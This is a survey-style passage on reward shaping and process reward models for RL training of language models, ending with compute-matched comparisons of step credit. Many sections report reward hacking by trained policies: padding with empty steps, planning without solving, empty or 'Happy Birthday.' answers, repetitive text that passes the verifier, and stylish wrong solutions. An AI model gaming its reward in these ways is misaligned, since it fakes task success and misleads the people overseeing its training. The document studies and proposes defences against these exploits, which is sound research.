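An added reward that preserves the best policy may not help training find it sooner. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is each state's value under the best policy. With this potential, the remaining value of every state is zero, so the immediate reward is enough to identify the best move. But a designer who knew that potential would already know how to solve the task.

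Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for algorithms that store an estimate of each action's value, potential-based rewards lead to the same updates as starting from different estimates. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess. Parr (2024) warns in *Shaping* that a bad guess can slow learning and waste exploration, though the best policy stays the same.

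Language models are usually trained with policy gradients, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for these methods, potential-based rewards leave the average update unchanged but can make individual updates noisier. Suppose two possible next tokens are equally likely and equally good, and half of all rollouts succeed. The variance of the update is then proportional to the average of (R − Φ)², where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and Φ is the potential. That average is 0.5 without a potential. It falls to 0.25 if the potential equals the true value of 0.5, but rises thirteenfold to 6.5 if the potential is 3.

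With a finite number of rollouts, this noise can push the policy in the wrong direction. The guarantee covers only the average update and the best policy, so a particular training run can still end with a poor policy. The added reward also leaves in place any incentive that the verifier's errors create.

### Why PRM scores usually fall outside it

Most PRMs rate the quality of each step, and training often adds up the ratings. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which rewards steps in formal proofs, notes that its rewards along any one proof attempt can be written as differences in a suitable potential. The same is true of any step scores in a written solution if each score depends only on the text so far. That text contains every earlier step, so the designer can define the potential as the running total of the scores.

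For language models, writing the reward as a difference in potential therefore doesn't guarantee that the goal stays unchanged. That depends on the final potential. Suppose a wrong solution has four steps that the PRM scores at 0.9 each. Its running total ends at 3.6, and nothing subtracts that total at the end. A correct solution with two such steps gets 1.8 from the PRM and 1 from the verifier, so its total of 2.8 is lower than the wrong solution's. The Lean paper uses potentials to explain its design and does not claim that its rewards preserve the best policy.

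*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a model's rating of the reasoning so far as the potential. The differences between successive ratings add up to the rating of the finished response, a leftover term that can be hard to spot. By Grześ's argument, that rating becomes part of the goal. A wrong answer with a high rating could then earn more reward than a right answer with a low one, unless the bonus is small or only correct answers receive it.

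A starting potential can also cause problems if the policy can influence it. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. It asks for the model's answer before and after the model uses this tool, scores each answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and rewards the difference. Writing the right answer early raises both scores, so it doesn't increase the difference. However, the model writes some reasoning before the first check, and that reasoning can affect the first score. Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, which the tool then corrects, earns a reward of 2, while reasoning that is right from the start earns 0. Since a positive difference also reinforces the reasoning before the tool call, the model could learn to delay its answer. *TACO* uses a separate rule to direct outcome credit to the parts of the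 response that produced the outcome, but this rule gives no extra credit for solving the problem without the tool.

Some designers give up exact invariance on purpose. In *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026), the potential is the model's success rate when forced to answer within a few tokens, and the discount falls from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment gets longer. If a long segment leaves the potential unchanged at 0.25, it gets 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.025 instead of 0. At 0.75, it gets −0.075. The penalty for padding therefore grows as the model becomes more likely to succeed. Ai and colleagues prove that correct solutions still earn more in total than wrong ones, whatever their length. On three small models, the method raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks by 2.6 to 3.8 points compared with GRPO and used 23–32% fewer tokens. These gains don't come from the discount alone,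 because the method also gives more credit to tokens where the model was uncertain.

Simpler bonuses can also change the goal unintentionally. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempt earns the most reward.

### Correcting PRM scores for verifiable rewards

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models on Verifiable Rewards*, an extended abstract at the AAMAS conference, adapt two methods for making an arbitrary step reward safe. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts the rollout's average step score from each score:

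F′ₜ = Fₜ − mean of F over the rollout

Scores of 1, 1, 1 and −1 become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The corrected scores always sum to zero, so the rollout's total reward equals its outcome reward.

Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) lowers a wrong solution's scores only enough to keep its total just below what a correct solution can earn. It raises a correct solution's scores only when its total would otherwise be lower than a wrong solution's.

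Forbes and colleagues tested both on VersaPRM, a collection of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with each line labeled 1 for good or −1 for poor. They added the step scores to the outcome reward and checked which solutions to each question earned the highest total. They used an earlier correction, called Delta, as a comparison.

| Step scores | Correct and highest | Correct but lower | Wrong but highest | Wrong and lower |
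|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

With the original labels, 30% of the solutions with the highest total were wrong. Correct solutions with lower totals are a milder problem, because in some cases every solution that scored higher may also have been correct. Delta fixed nearly all of those cases but gave more wrong solutions the highest total.

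GRM's result is perfect because its scores sum to zero and so can't change a total. The test used stored solutions and no training, so it shows that the incentive is gone from the totals, but not that a policy would learn well from the corrected scores.

The effect of the corrected scores also depends on how training assigns them. If every token gets the rollout's total, as in ordinary GRPO, the step scores cancel out. If each step gets only the rewards from that point on, GRM can still favour a worse step, because its average includes later steps and so an early step's correction depends on what the policy writes afterwards. Forbes and colleagues dropped one of the conditions that earlier versions of GRM placed on this dependence.

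Suppose a solution has two steps and the first scores 0. The policy can finish with a polished step that scores 1 and succeeds 60% of the time, or a plain step that scores 0 and succeeds 90% of the time. With the polished step, the average score is 0.5, so the corrected scores are −0.5 and +0.5. The second step's credit then averages 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, compared with 0.9 for the plain step, so training favours the polished one. The compensating −0.5 goes to the first step, so it can't discourage the policy from choosing the polished second step. If training instead subtracted the accumulated score at the end, as Grześ's condition requires, the polished step's credit would average 0.6 and training would favour the plain one.

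## How models exploit step rewards

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Delta, the correction that Forbes and colleagues used for comparison, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They had added PRM scores to the outcome reward, and their policy had learned to earn high PRM scores by writing steps that did not help solve the problem.

### Padding a solution with empty steps

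The team used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. A correct answer received a reward of 5, and each step received its PRM score, which could not exceed 1. The PRM was trained on labels produced by sampling, as in *Math-Shepherd*.

In one example, the trained policy had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, … Its solution begins with the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 although they contain no mathematics. Later steps consist of a single word or an emoji, and "Step nothing" scored 0.13. The solution's total reward was 146.42, so it must have had more than 140 steps.

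The process reward model (PRM) gave the late steps low scores, but those scores were still positive, so each extra step increased the total reward. Thirty-nine steps like "Step nothing" would add more reward than a correct answer.

Gao and colleagues then tested padding by inserting lines such as "Step done." or copies of a step from the middle into a finished solution. Both raised the total PRM score. The score still rose when they applied a penalty for each step. Dividing it by the number of steps worked better, but repeating the last sentence enough times could still raise the score above the original solution's.

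The table shows accuracy on MATH when the model always picks its most probable next token. Training lasted five passes over the data.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers + a model trained on outcomes | 30.57% |
| Correct answers + PRM scores, after one pass | 11.16% |
| Correct answers + normalized PRM scores, after two passes | 29.66% |
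| Correct answers + normalized PRM scores, after five passes | 12.36% |
| Correct answers + PRM scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answers + PRM scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers + PRM scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Training with raw PRM scores made the model far worse after a single pass. Normalizing the scores with the method from *DeepSeekMath* delayed the collapse until the third pass, so a short run can make a step reward look safer than it is. The reward model trained on outcomes did no harm but added nothing, because it only estimated the result that the verifier already provided.

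### Clip and Delta

Both repairs limit what a policy can earn by writing more steps. If pₖ is the PRM's score for step k, Clip replaces it with

rₖ = min(pₖ − η, 0)

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses. With η at 0.7, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.2 earns −0.5. No step earns a positive reward, so padding can't raise the total.

Delta subtracts the next step's score. In a solution with K steps,

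rₖ = pₖ − pₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two
rₖ = pₖ for the second-to-last step
rₖ = 0 for the last step, which already receives the outcome reward

Training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step on. Under Delta, all the later scores in this sum cancel, so step k is credited with its own score, pₖ, plus the outcome reward. The next table compares Delta with potential-based shaping that uses the PRM score as the potential, for a solution whose first three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3.

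| Step | Delta reward | Delta, summed to the end | Shaping reward | Shaping, summed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | 0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 (last) | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Delta subtracts the new score from the old one, the reverse of shaping. The reversed sign alone would be harmless, because a potential can be negative, but Delta also gives each difference as a reward one step early. Under shaping, the sum for step 2 is −0.9, which was fixed before the policy chose step 2. Under Delta, the sum is 0.8, the score of step 2 itself, so it depends on the policy's choice. The theorem of Ng and colleagues therefore does not cover Delta.

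The policy can therefore still gain reward by choosing steps that score well but make a correct answer less likely. If a correct answer earns 5, a step that scores 0.9 and leaves a 60% chance of success has an average credit of 0.9 + 3.0 = 3.9. A step that scores 0.3 and leaves a 70% chance has 0.3 + 3.5 = 3.8, so training favours the worse step. Delta also leaves the first step's score in the solution's total. With some scores and weights, this can lift a wrong solution above a correct one, as the test by Forbes and colleagues showed, but it can't with the weights here, because a wrong solution earns at most 1 and a correct one at least 5.

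Delta removes the reward for extra steps but still gives more reward to steps with high PRM scores. If an empty step scores 0.98, a useful calculation scores 0.75 and both leave the same chance of success, Delta gives the empty step more reward. Applying Clip first, with a threshold of 0.7, sets both scores to 0. This may be why the combination did best.

The final gain, from 30.58% to 31.44%, was small, equal to 43 of the 5,000 test problems. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models with up to seven billion parameters. Across all six, adding the repaired scores to the outcome reward raised accuracy on MATH by an average of 0.4 points, though one model did slightly worse. When the models sampled their answers at random instead, the average gain was 1.2 points. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts barely changed. The repairs thus made a very harmful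 reward slightly helpful, and most of the small model's improvement came from rewarding correct answers.

### The minimum instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues consider summing step scores the main cause of the problem, because the range of possible totals grows with the number of steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that summing accumulates the PRM's errors, which the policy can then exploit.

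Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about rotating a complex number, which their model got wrong during training. The model plans its solution in the first three steps and carries it out in the other six. Their PRM, which can give negative scores, detected the mistakes.

| Step | PRM score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 |
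| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The PRM's scores are reasonable, but they add up to more if the policy stops after step 3, because it keeps the rewards and avoids the penalties. This is why the policy learned to plan without solving the problem.

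PURE gives the lowest step score in a solution to every step up to and including the one that earned it, and gives later steps nothing. Researchers often use PRMs in a similar way to choose among finished solutions, where one bad step is enough to reject an argument. In the example, every step up to the worst one becomes less likely, much as it would if the policy were trained on the final answer alone.

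In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation. It multiplies each score pᵢ by a weight and then sums as usual:

pᵢ* = pᵢ · exp(−pᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−pⱼ/T)

The weights add up to 1, and the lowest scores get the largest weights. As T approaches 0, the weight on the lowest score approaches 1, so the weighted sum approaches the minimum score. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1.

Summing positive step scores encourages a policy to pad its solution with extra steps. Using the minimum score instead removes this incentive, because adding a step can't raise the minimum if the other steps' scores stay the same. But under the same condition, leaving out a step can't lower the minimum, so the policy is encouraged to write less.

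### From endless planning to empty answers

Training with summed scores collapsed after about 25 updates. By update 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. One response to a trigonometry problem has seven titled steps, each naming an identity to apply or a term to rewrite, but contains no calculations.

The policy found another exploit when the team subtracted an average reward for each step, taken from other solutions to the same problem. This penalized solutions with many steps. The software treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and put whole solutions into one step. One of these solutions gave the median of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32 as √545, about 23.3, when the correct length is 30. The team fixed this by calculating the average per token instead of per step.

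The last exploit appeared even with the minimum. After 270 updates on PRM scores alone, the policy began to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score can't depend on whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run without verified answers and consider it inevitable with PRMs of this design.

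Other teams have reported similar results. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-7B learning to give empty or nonsensical responses that a conventional PRM scored highly. With an unsupervised PRM, trained without step labels, reward hacking began much later and the responses were longer. When the researchers trained a conventional PRM on labels that imitated the unsupervised PRM, the trivial exploits disappeared, which suggests that the labels mattered more than the training algorithm. In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), the policies became brief and cautious, and they often analysed the given conditions thoroughly but then drew a wrong conclusion.

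### The effect of verified answers

Cheng and colleagues compared three rewards on about 8,000 problems. One run used only PRM scores, another used only a check of the final answer, and the third used PRM scores on every problem and answer checks on 800 of them. All the PRM runs in this table used the minimum. Each figure is an average over five benchmarks for the best saved version of that model.

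| Model | Before training | PRM scores only | 8,000 answers only | PRM scores and 800 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Policies trained with the PRM and no answers improved about as much as those that had all 8,000 answers, but only if a good version was saved before the collapse. The 800 answers kept training stable and raised the averages further.

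The combination's largest gain over answer checking, 5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is less reliable than it looks because 4.5 of those points came from AMC 2023, where it solved nine more of the 40 problems. The gains for the other two models were smaller but more evenly spread across tests.

The project's training records, *Logs of PURE*, also complicate the claim that summation is the main cause. When the team verified all 8,000 answers, training with summed scores was stable and the model averaged 51.2%, compared with 50.9% using the minimum. The minimum was crucial when few or no answers were verified but made little difference when all of them were. The records also show an average of 48.3% with only 80 verified answers. The 53.3% with 800 verified answers probably includes some luck, since verifying 800 is unlikely to be better than verifying 8,000.

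### A collapse that the verifier did not prevent

Verified answers did not always keep training stable. In another run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with verified answers and twice the usual weight on PRM scores. Training was stable for 360 updates, during which the wrong solutions were longer and more repetitive than the correct ones. At update 361, long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the verifier. By update 365, rewards and accuracy had fallen sharply.

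The verifier checked only the answer, so it gave full credit to correct but repetitive solutions. The PRM could in principle have penalized the repetition, but its training data contained no examples of it. The team then gave a reward of 0 to correct solutions in which a program found identical passages. This helped little, because the policy learned to repeat the same content in different words.

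Cheng and colleagues conclude that the repetitive solutions caused the collapse. The timing supports this, but removing the reward for detectable repetition did not prevent the collapse, and they did not test a run in which no repetition earned a reward. The doubled PRM scores may also have contributed. The run still shows that a correct answer can follow text that is not worth reinforcing.

### Training on PRM scores alone

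In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using PRM scores as the only reward and tracking accuracy separately. They did this with two PRMs based on different ideas of a good step.

Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success, so the team used its score after the last step as the reward. The policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, and its average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while its accuracy never exceeded 4%.

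To find out how much of the gain came from style, the team had another model reword the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Accuracy was below 4%, so much of the remaining gain may come from wrong mathematics that the PRM rates highly.

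The other PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. It is trained to find the first error, so the lowest step score was used as the reward. Within 100 updates the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM could find errors in complete solutions, but this sentence received the maximum reward because it contains no error, even though it solves nothing.

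The same PRM had seemed robust in an earlier test. Tiwari and colleagues searched for sequences of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions when added to them. On solutions not used in the search, adding 100 tokens raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The Qwen PRM's average rose slightly with one token, from 0.287 to 0.309, but fell to 0.245 with 100. The team suggests this happened because tokens that raised one step's score lowered the scores of others, and a solution's score was that of its lowest-scoring step. Models trained with reinforcement learning raised their scores differently, by leaving material out of their solutions.

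### How far these failures generalize

The small policy in these experiments could solve almost none of the very hard problems it was given, so it had little chance of raising its score without exploiting the reward. In PURE, models with up to seven billion parameters were trained with the minimum score on easier problems. They improved for more than 200 updates before they too stopped solving the problems. Easier problems and a larger policy may therefore delay the failure without preventing it.

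The lack of an outcome reward matters more. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same small Skywork PRM but combined its scores with rewards for accuracy and format, in the ratio 3:4:1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.7% to 36.7%, and it also improved on five other benchmarks. Its average PRM score on the AIME rose only from 0.24 to 0.31.

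*Step-GRPO* also combines the step scores differently, into one reward for the whole solution that gives somewhat more weight to early steps and shrinks as the number of steps grows. Among the simpler rules it tested, using the highest step score hardly improved accuracy, while using the average or the minimum improved it more but led to longer solutions. *Step-GRPO*'s better results may come partly from how the scores were combined and partly from the stronger starting model. Even so, they show that a PRM that fails as the only reward can still work as part of a combined reward.

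An outcome reward does not always stop a policy from padding its solutions with extra steps. Gao and colleagues used one, but their policy could still earn far more from 140 steps than from a correct answer. *Step-GRPO* limits the PRM's contribution to each solution's reward, which makes it much harder for padding to outweigh the answer.

### Rewarding steps only in correct solutions

A stricter defence is to ignore step scores whenever the answer is wrong. *ReCode* (2025) does this for programming. It gives a program 1 plus a reward for the quality of the reasoning if the program passes all its tests, and nothing otherwise. Liu and colleagues list two similar methods in their survey. Posterior-GRPO rewards the reasoning only if the code runs correctly, and another method compares PRM scores only among correct answers.

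No wrong solution can then earn more than a correct one, however highly the PRM scores it. The step scores also help when every solution in a group is correct. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, but this method can still favour the solutions with better reasoning.

*ReCode* describes correctness as a hard constraint, which is true for each solution but not for the policy's average reward. Suppose one way of writing programs succeeds 90% of the time and, when it does, earns 1 for correctness and 0.5 for reasoning. Its average reward is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. Another way succeeds only 80% of the time but earns 0.9 for reasoning when it does, so its average is 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52. Training would favour the second way, even though it is less reliable. If the reasoning reward counted for only a tenth as much, the averages would be about 0.95 and 0.87, and training would favour the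 more reliable way.

GRPO can also penalize correct solutions because it subtracts the group's average score. A correct solution with unusual reasoning gets a negative advantage if most of the others are correct and have higher scores. The policy can still exploit the PRM within correct solutions, for instance by padding them.

The drawback is greatest on hard problems. If every solution in a group is wrong, no step gets a reward, and step rewards lose their main advantage over outcome reward. Agrawal and colleagues did the opposite and used a PRM only for groups with no correct answer. This provides a signal where it is most useful, but these groups have no correct answer to limit the effect of the PRM's errors.

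### Fading out or updating the step reward

Step scores usually help at first and do harm later, so designers can also reduce the weight on them over time. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on an agent that edits video. When the weight was fixed, the step scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept inspecting the video and gathering evidence, but it often stopped before producing a result. On all but one type of task, it did worse than an agent trained on outcomes alone.

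The researchers then reduced the weight on the step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30, which lessened the problem. The agent also reasoned longer and reflected more often than with a fixed weight, so it kept some of the habits that the step scores had encouraged. After the weight reaches zero, only the outcome is rewarded, as when Moonshot AI fades out its bonuses for parallel work. It is hard to choose when to remove the step scores, because the timing of a collapse varies. In PURE, it came after about 25 updates with summed scores and about 270 with the minimum score.

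Updating the PRM addresses the cause more directly. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that when an agent was trained with a PRM built from 10,000 rollouts, its success rate peaked and then fell while its PRM scores kept rising. The paper suggests two explanations: the policy had moved too far from the rollouts used to train the PRM, and there were too few of those rollouts. Its method therefore alternates between training a new PRM on rollouts from the latest policy and training the policy with that PRM.

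PRIME updates its scoring model after every batch. If the policy starts writing empty steps and gets the answer wrong, the verifier marks those solutions as failures, and the next update lowers their score. An exploit that leads to wrong answers should therefore not last long. This may explain why updating the scoring model worked better than keeping it fixed in the experiments by Cui and colleagues.

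The protection is only as good as the verifier. A scoring model that kept learning would have learned that the repetitive solutions in PURE were good, because their answers were correct. Where no program can check the answer, new labels have to come from people or another model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

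### Conditional Reward Modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, a paper at the ICLR conference, redesigned the score itself. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), trains a model to estimate h(t), the probability that step t makes a correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the solution is still sound after step t is then

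S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). The rewards for a whole solution of T steps add up to log S(T), so the total depends on how likely the model thinks it is that the entire solution is correct.

Suppose a solution has three steps with h equal to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.5. The rewards are −0.02, −0.02 and −0.69, and S(T) is 0.48. An empty step with h equal to 0.01 would add a reward of −0.01. As with Clip, no step earns a positive reward, so adding 140 empty steps would lower the total.

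Unlike value, S(t) can never rise. In the fraction problem, setting up the right equation raised the policy's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.75. CRM can give that step a reward of at most 0, so it can penalize harmful steps but can't directly reward progress.

The team derives the reward from potential-based shaping, with log S(t) as the potential. The guarantee described earlier does not apply because the potential is not zero at the end of the solution. If training subtracted the final potential, the rewards for every solution would add up to zero, and runs without verified answers would have no overall objective. In those runs, the objective is therefore the remaining log S(T), and the policy can still exploit any mistake the model makes in estimating it.

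The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several step rewards. These are averages of its accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Step reward | Without verified answers | With verified answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| PRIME | – | 44.5% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

With the ordinary PRM, rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell and the solutions filled with repeated text. In one example, the policy works through most of an arithmetic sequence problem and then repeats "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over. Training with CRM stayed stable without verified answers, and the resulting policy had a higher average than one trained on correct answers alone.

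Part of that lead comes from the 2024 AIME, on which CRM solved 13 of 30 problems without verified answers and 10 with them. Scores on a test that small can easily vary by three problems. Excluding the AIME, the lead is still about three points, 49.6% to 46.4%.

CRM's gain seems to require both the conditional estimates and the logarithm. The team also trained a policy on the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores. Those rewards can't be positive either, but the policy averaged only 35.3%, so rewards that never rise above zero do not fully explain the result. A version of CRM with a linear reward instead of a logarithm averaged 36.8%.

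CRM's formula does not rule out the empty answers that ended PURE's runs. The highest possible total reward is zero, and a response that makes no claims could come close to it unless the reward model has learned that such a response can't be correct. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained their reward model on attempted solutions from *Math-Shepherd*, which provide little signal for learning this, but they report no collapse into empty answers.

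## Whether step credit speeds up learning

Even if a step reward resists exploitation, it is worth using only if it improves the policy more than another use of the same resources would. Researchers measure those resources in four main ways, and a method can use less by one measure but more by another.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Judgments of steps or answers | The computation for training |
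| Updates | Changes to the policy's parameters | The text that each update requires |
| Generated tokens | All text sampled during training, including continuations and discarded rollouts | The time for scoring and for the updates themselves |
| GPU time | Sampling, scoring and updating together | Work done beforehand, such as training a PRM |

The gains described so far are measured in different units. PRIME's 2.5-fold gain is in updates, the five- to sixfold gain from prover credit is in rollouts during reinforcement learning, and VinePPO's gain over PPO is in time.

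### Learning from totals

Theorists measure learning speed by the number of labelled attempts a learner needs. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two learners that train on a fixed collection of attempts. One sees the true reward for every step, and the other sees only the outcome reward, which is the sum of the step rewards. The paper proves that the difference in how many attempts they need is at most polynomial in the number of steps, provided that the attempts cover the relevant situations well enough. Many researchers had expected the learner that sees only the sum to need exponentially more attempts as tasks grew longer.

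The proof gives a procedure for recovering step rewards from totals:

1. Split the attempts into two halves.
2. On one half, find the step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals.
3. Use them to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half.
4. Train on that half with any algorithm that needs step rewards.

The error in a policy's estimated reward is then at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n)

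where H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. C is the coverage number. It compares how often the new policy takes an action in a given situation with how often the policy that collected the data did so, and takes the largest such ratio. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps means that the bound requires eight times as many attempts for the same error.

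Suppose a task consists of 20 yes/no choices, earlier choices do not affect later situations, and the data come from random choices. Each option then appears in half of the attempts, so C is at most 2. Any particular sequence of 20 choices appears only about once in a million attempts. Earlier analyses of outcome reward depended on the larger figure of about a million.

A reward function fitted to the total reward of each attempt can contain errors that cancel. It might overrate step 2 by 0.3 and underrate step 5 by 0.3, and still get every total right. A new policy that takes step 2 but avoids step 5 would then expose the error. Jia and colleagues show that such cancellation can't happen often. If many attempts reach the same situation by different routes, what follows doesn't depend on the route. Errors after that point therefore can't cancel different errors before it in every attempt,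 so some of the totals would be wrong.

This argument applies only when different routes can lead to the same situation, which never happens in written text because the situation includes every earlier word. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of a related training method that token-level coverage essentially becomes coverage of whole solutions. Standard guarantees for step rewards depend on the same coverage number, so the two kinds of feedback remain comparable, but neither guarantee ensures fast learning when that number is huge.

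For a language model, coverage depends largely on how often the model already succeeds. Suppose a new policy writes only the correct solutions that the old policy would write, in the same proportions. If the old policy succeeds with probability p, the new policy writes each of them 1/p times as often, so C is 1/p. C is therefore 2 for a problem the old policy solves half the time and 1,000 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

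The theorem also defines step rewards more narrowly than most PRMs do, as parts of the outcome reward. When only the final answer counts, every earlier step has a true reward of zero, so revealing those rewards adds no information. Human labels can add information, such as that a right answer came from wrong reasoning. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between outcome and process supervision probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a statistical limit, but this doesn't follow for feedback that contains information missing from the outcome.

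The paper also proves that rewarding each step with the change in any policy's chance of success does not change which policy is best, as expected from potential-based shaping. Rewarding each step with the chance itself can lead to a worse policy, such as the one Setlur and colleagues observed, which kept rephrasing the question.

### An exponential gap in online learning

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by an overlapping team, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) ask whether total rewards are still enough when the policy collects its own attempts as it improves, as it does in reinforcement learning. Their algorithm sees only these totals. The number of attempts it needs is proportional to H³, where H is the number of steps in an attempt, and to the coverage of the best dataset anyone could collect for the task. This is within a factor of about H of what a comparable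 algorithm needs when it sees every step's reward.

They also construct a two-step problem in which learning from totals takes far more attempts than learning from step rewards. The reward depends on d unknown numbers. With step rewards, a learner needs about d² attempts to find a policy within a given distance of optimal. With totals alone, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d. Learning from totals here is as hard as a known search problem in which most choices earn the same reward, so trying them gives almost no information about where the good ones are.

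The two results are compatible because the guarantee for total rewards depends on coverage, while algorithms with step rewards can use the mathematical form of the reward instead. Chen and colleagues designed their example to be hard, and its early steps have their own rewards. The example proves that outcome reward is not equivalent to step reward in general, but it doesn't show that mathematics problems have this structure.

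A result from Chen and colleagues is relevant to frozen PRMs. Fitting step rewards first and training the policy afterward can work on a fixed dataset, but they show that it can fail when the policy collects its own data, however many attempts the policy makes. An inaccurate reward function can keep the policy from making the attempts that would correct that function, so their algorithm updates the reward function and the value estimates together.

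### A comparison at matched compute

Theory of this kind leaves out the text and time needed to estimate step credit. Singh and colleagues measured both in 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, giving every method the same amount of compute. They preregistered each study's hypotheses and main comparisons, but in their own repository rather than a public registry. The runs they compared used the same problems and evaluation samples, which made small differences easier to detect.

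Most tests of step credit used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems with numeric answers. Sampled credit, the Monte Carlo method described earlier, used four continuations from each of five cuts in a solution. Training added this credit to the usual GRPO advantage.

After the same number of updates, sampled credit was 1.5 percentage points ahead of GRPO. When both methods had generated 12.25 million tokens, it was 14.3 points behind. At equal GPU time, a comparison the team had not preregistered, it was 7.8 points behind and trailed in all twelve pairs of runs.

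The tokens spent on continuations caused the reversal. Sampled credit generates twenty continuations for every solution the policy trains on. Each is about half as long as a solution on average, so together they use as many tokens as ten extra solutions. That is ten elevenths of all tokens, or 91%, which matches the share the team measured. With the same token budget, GRPO could therefore make 584 updates, while sampled credit made 50. To break even, each update with sampled credit would have had to be about eleven times as useful as a GRPO update. The team estimated that it was 1.56 times as useful, based on an update's expected gain relative to its noise.

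The gap was smaller in GPU time because the policy never trains on the continuations. A GPU can generate many of them at once, and generating text takes less GPU time than training on it. Training used up the token budget in 0.14 hours with sampled credit and 0.43 hours with GRPO.

Sampled credit also trailed at equal tokens on three Qwen3 models, by 8.0 to 10.0 points, and on GSM8K by 9.8.

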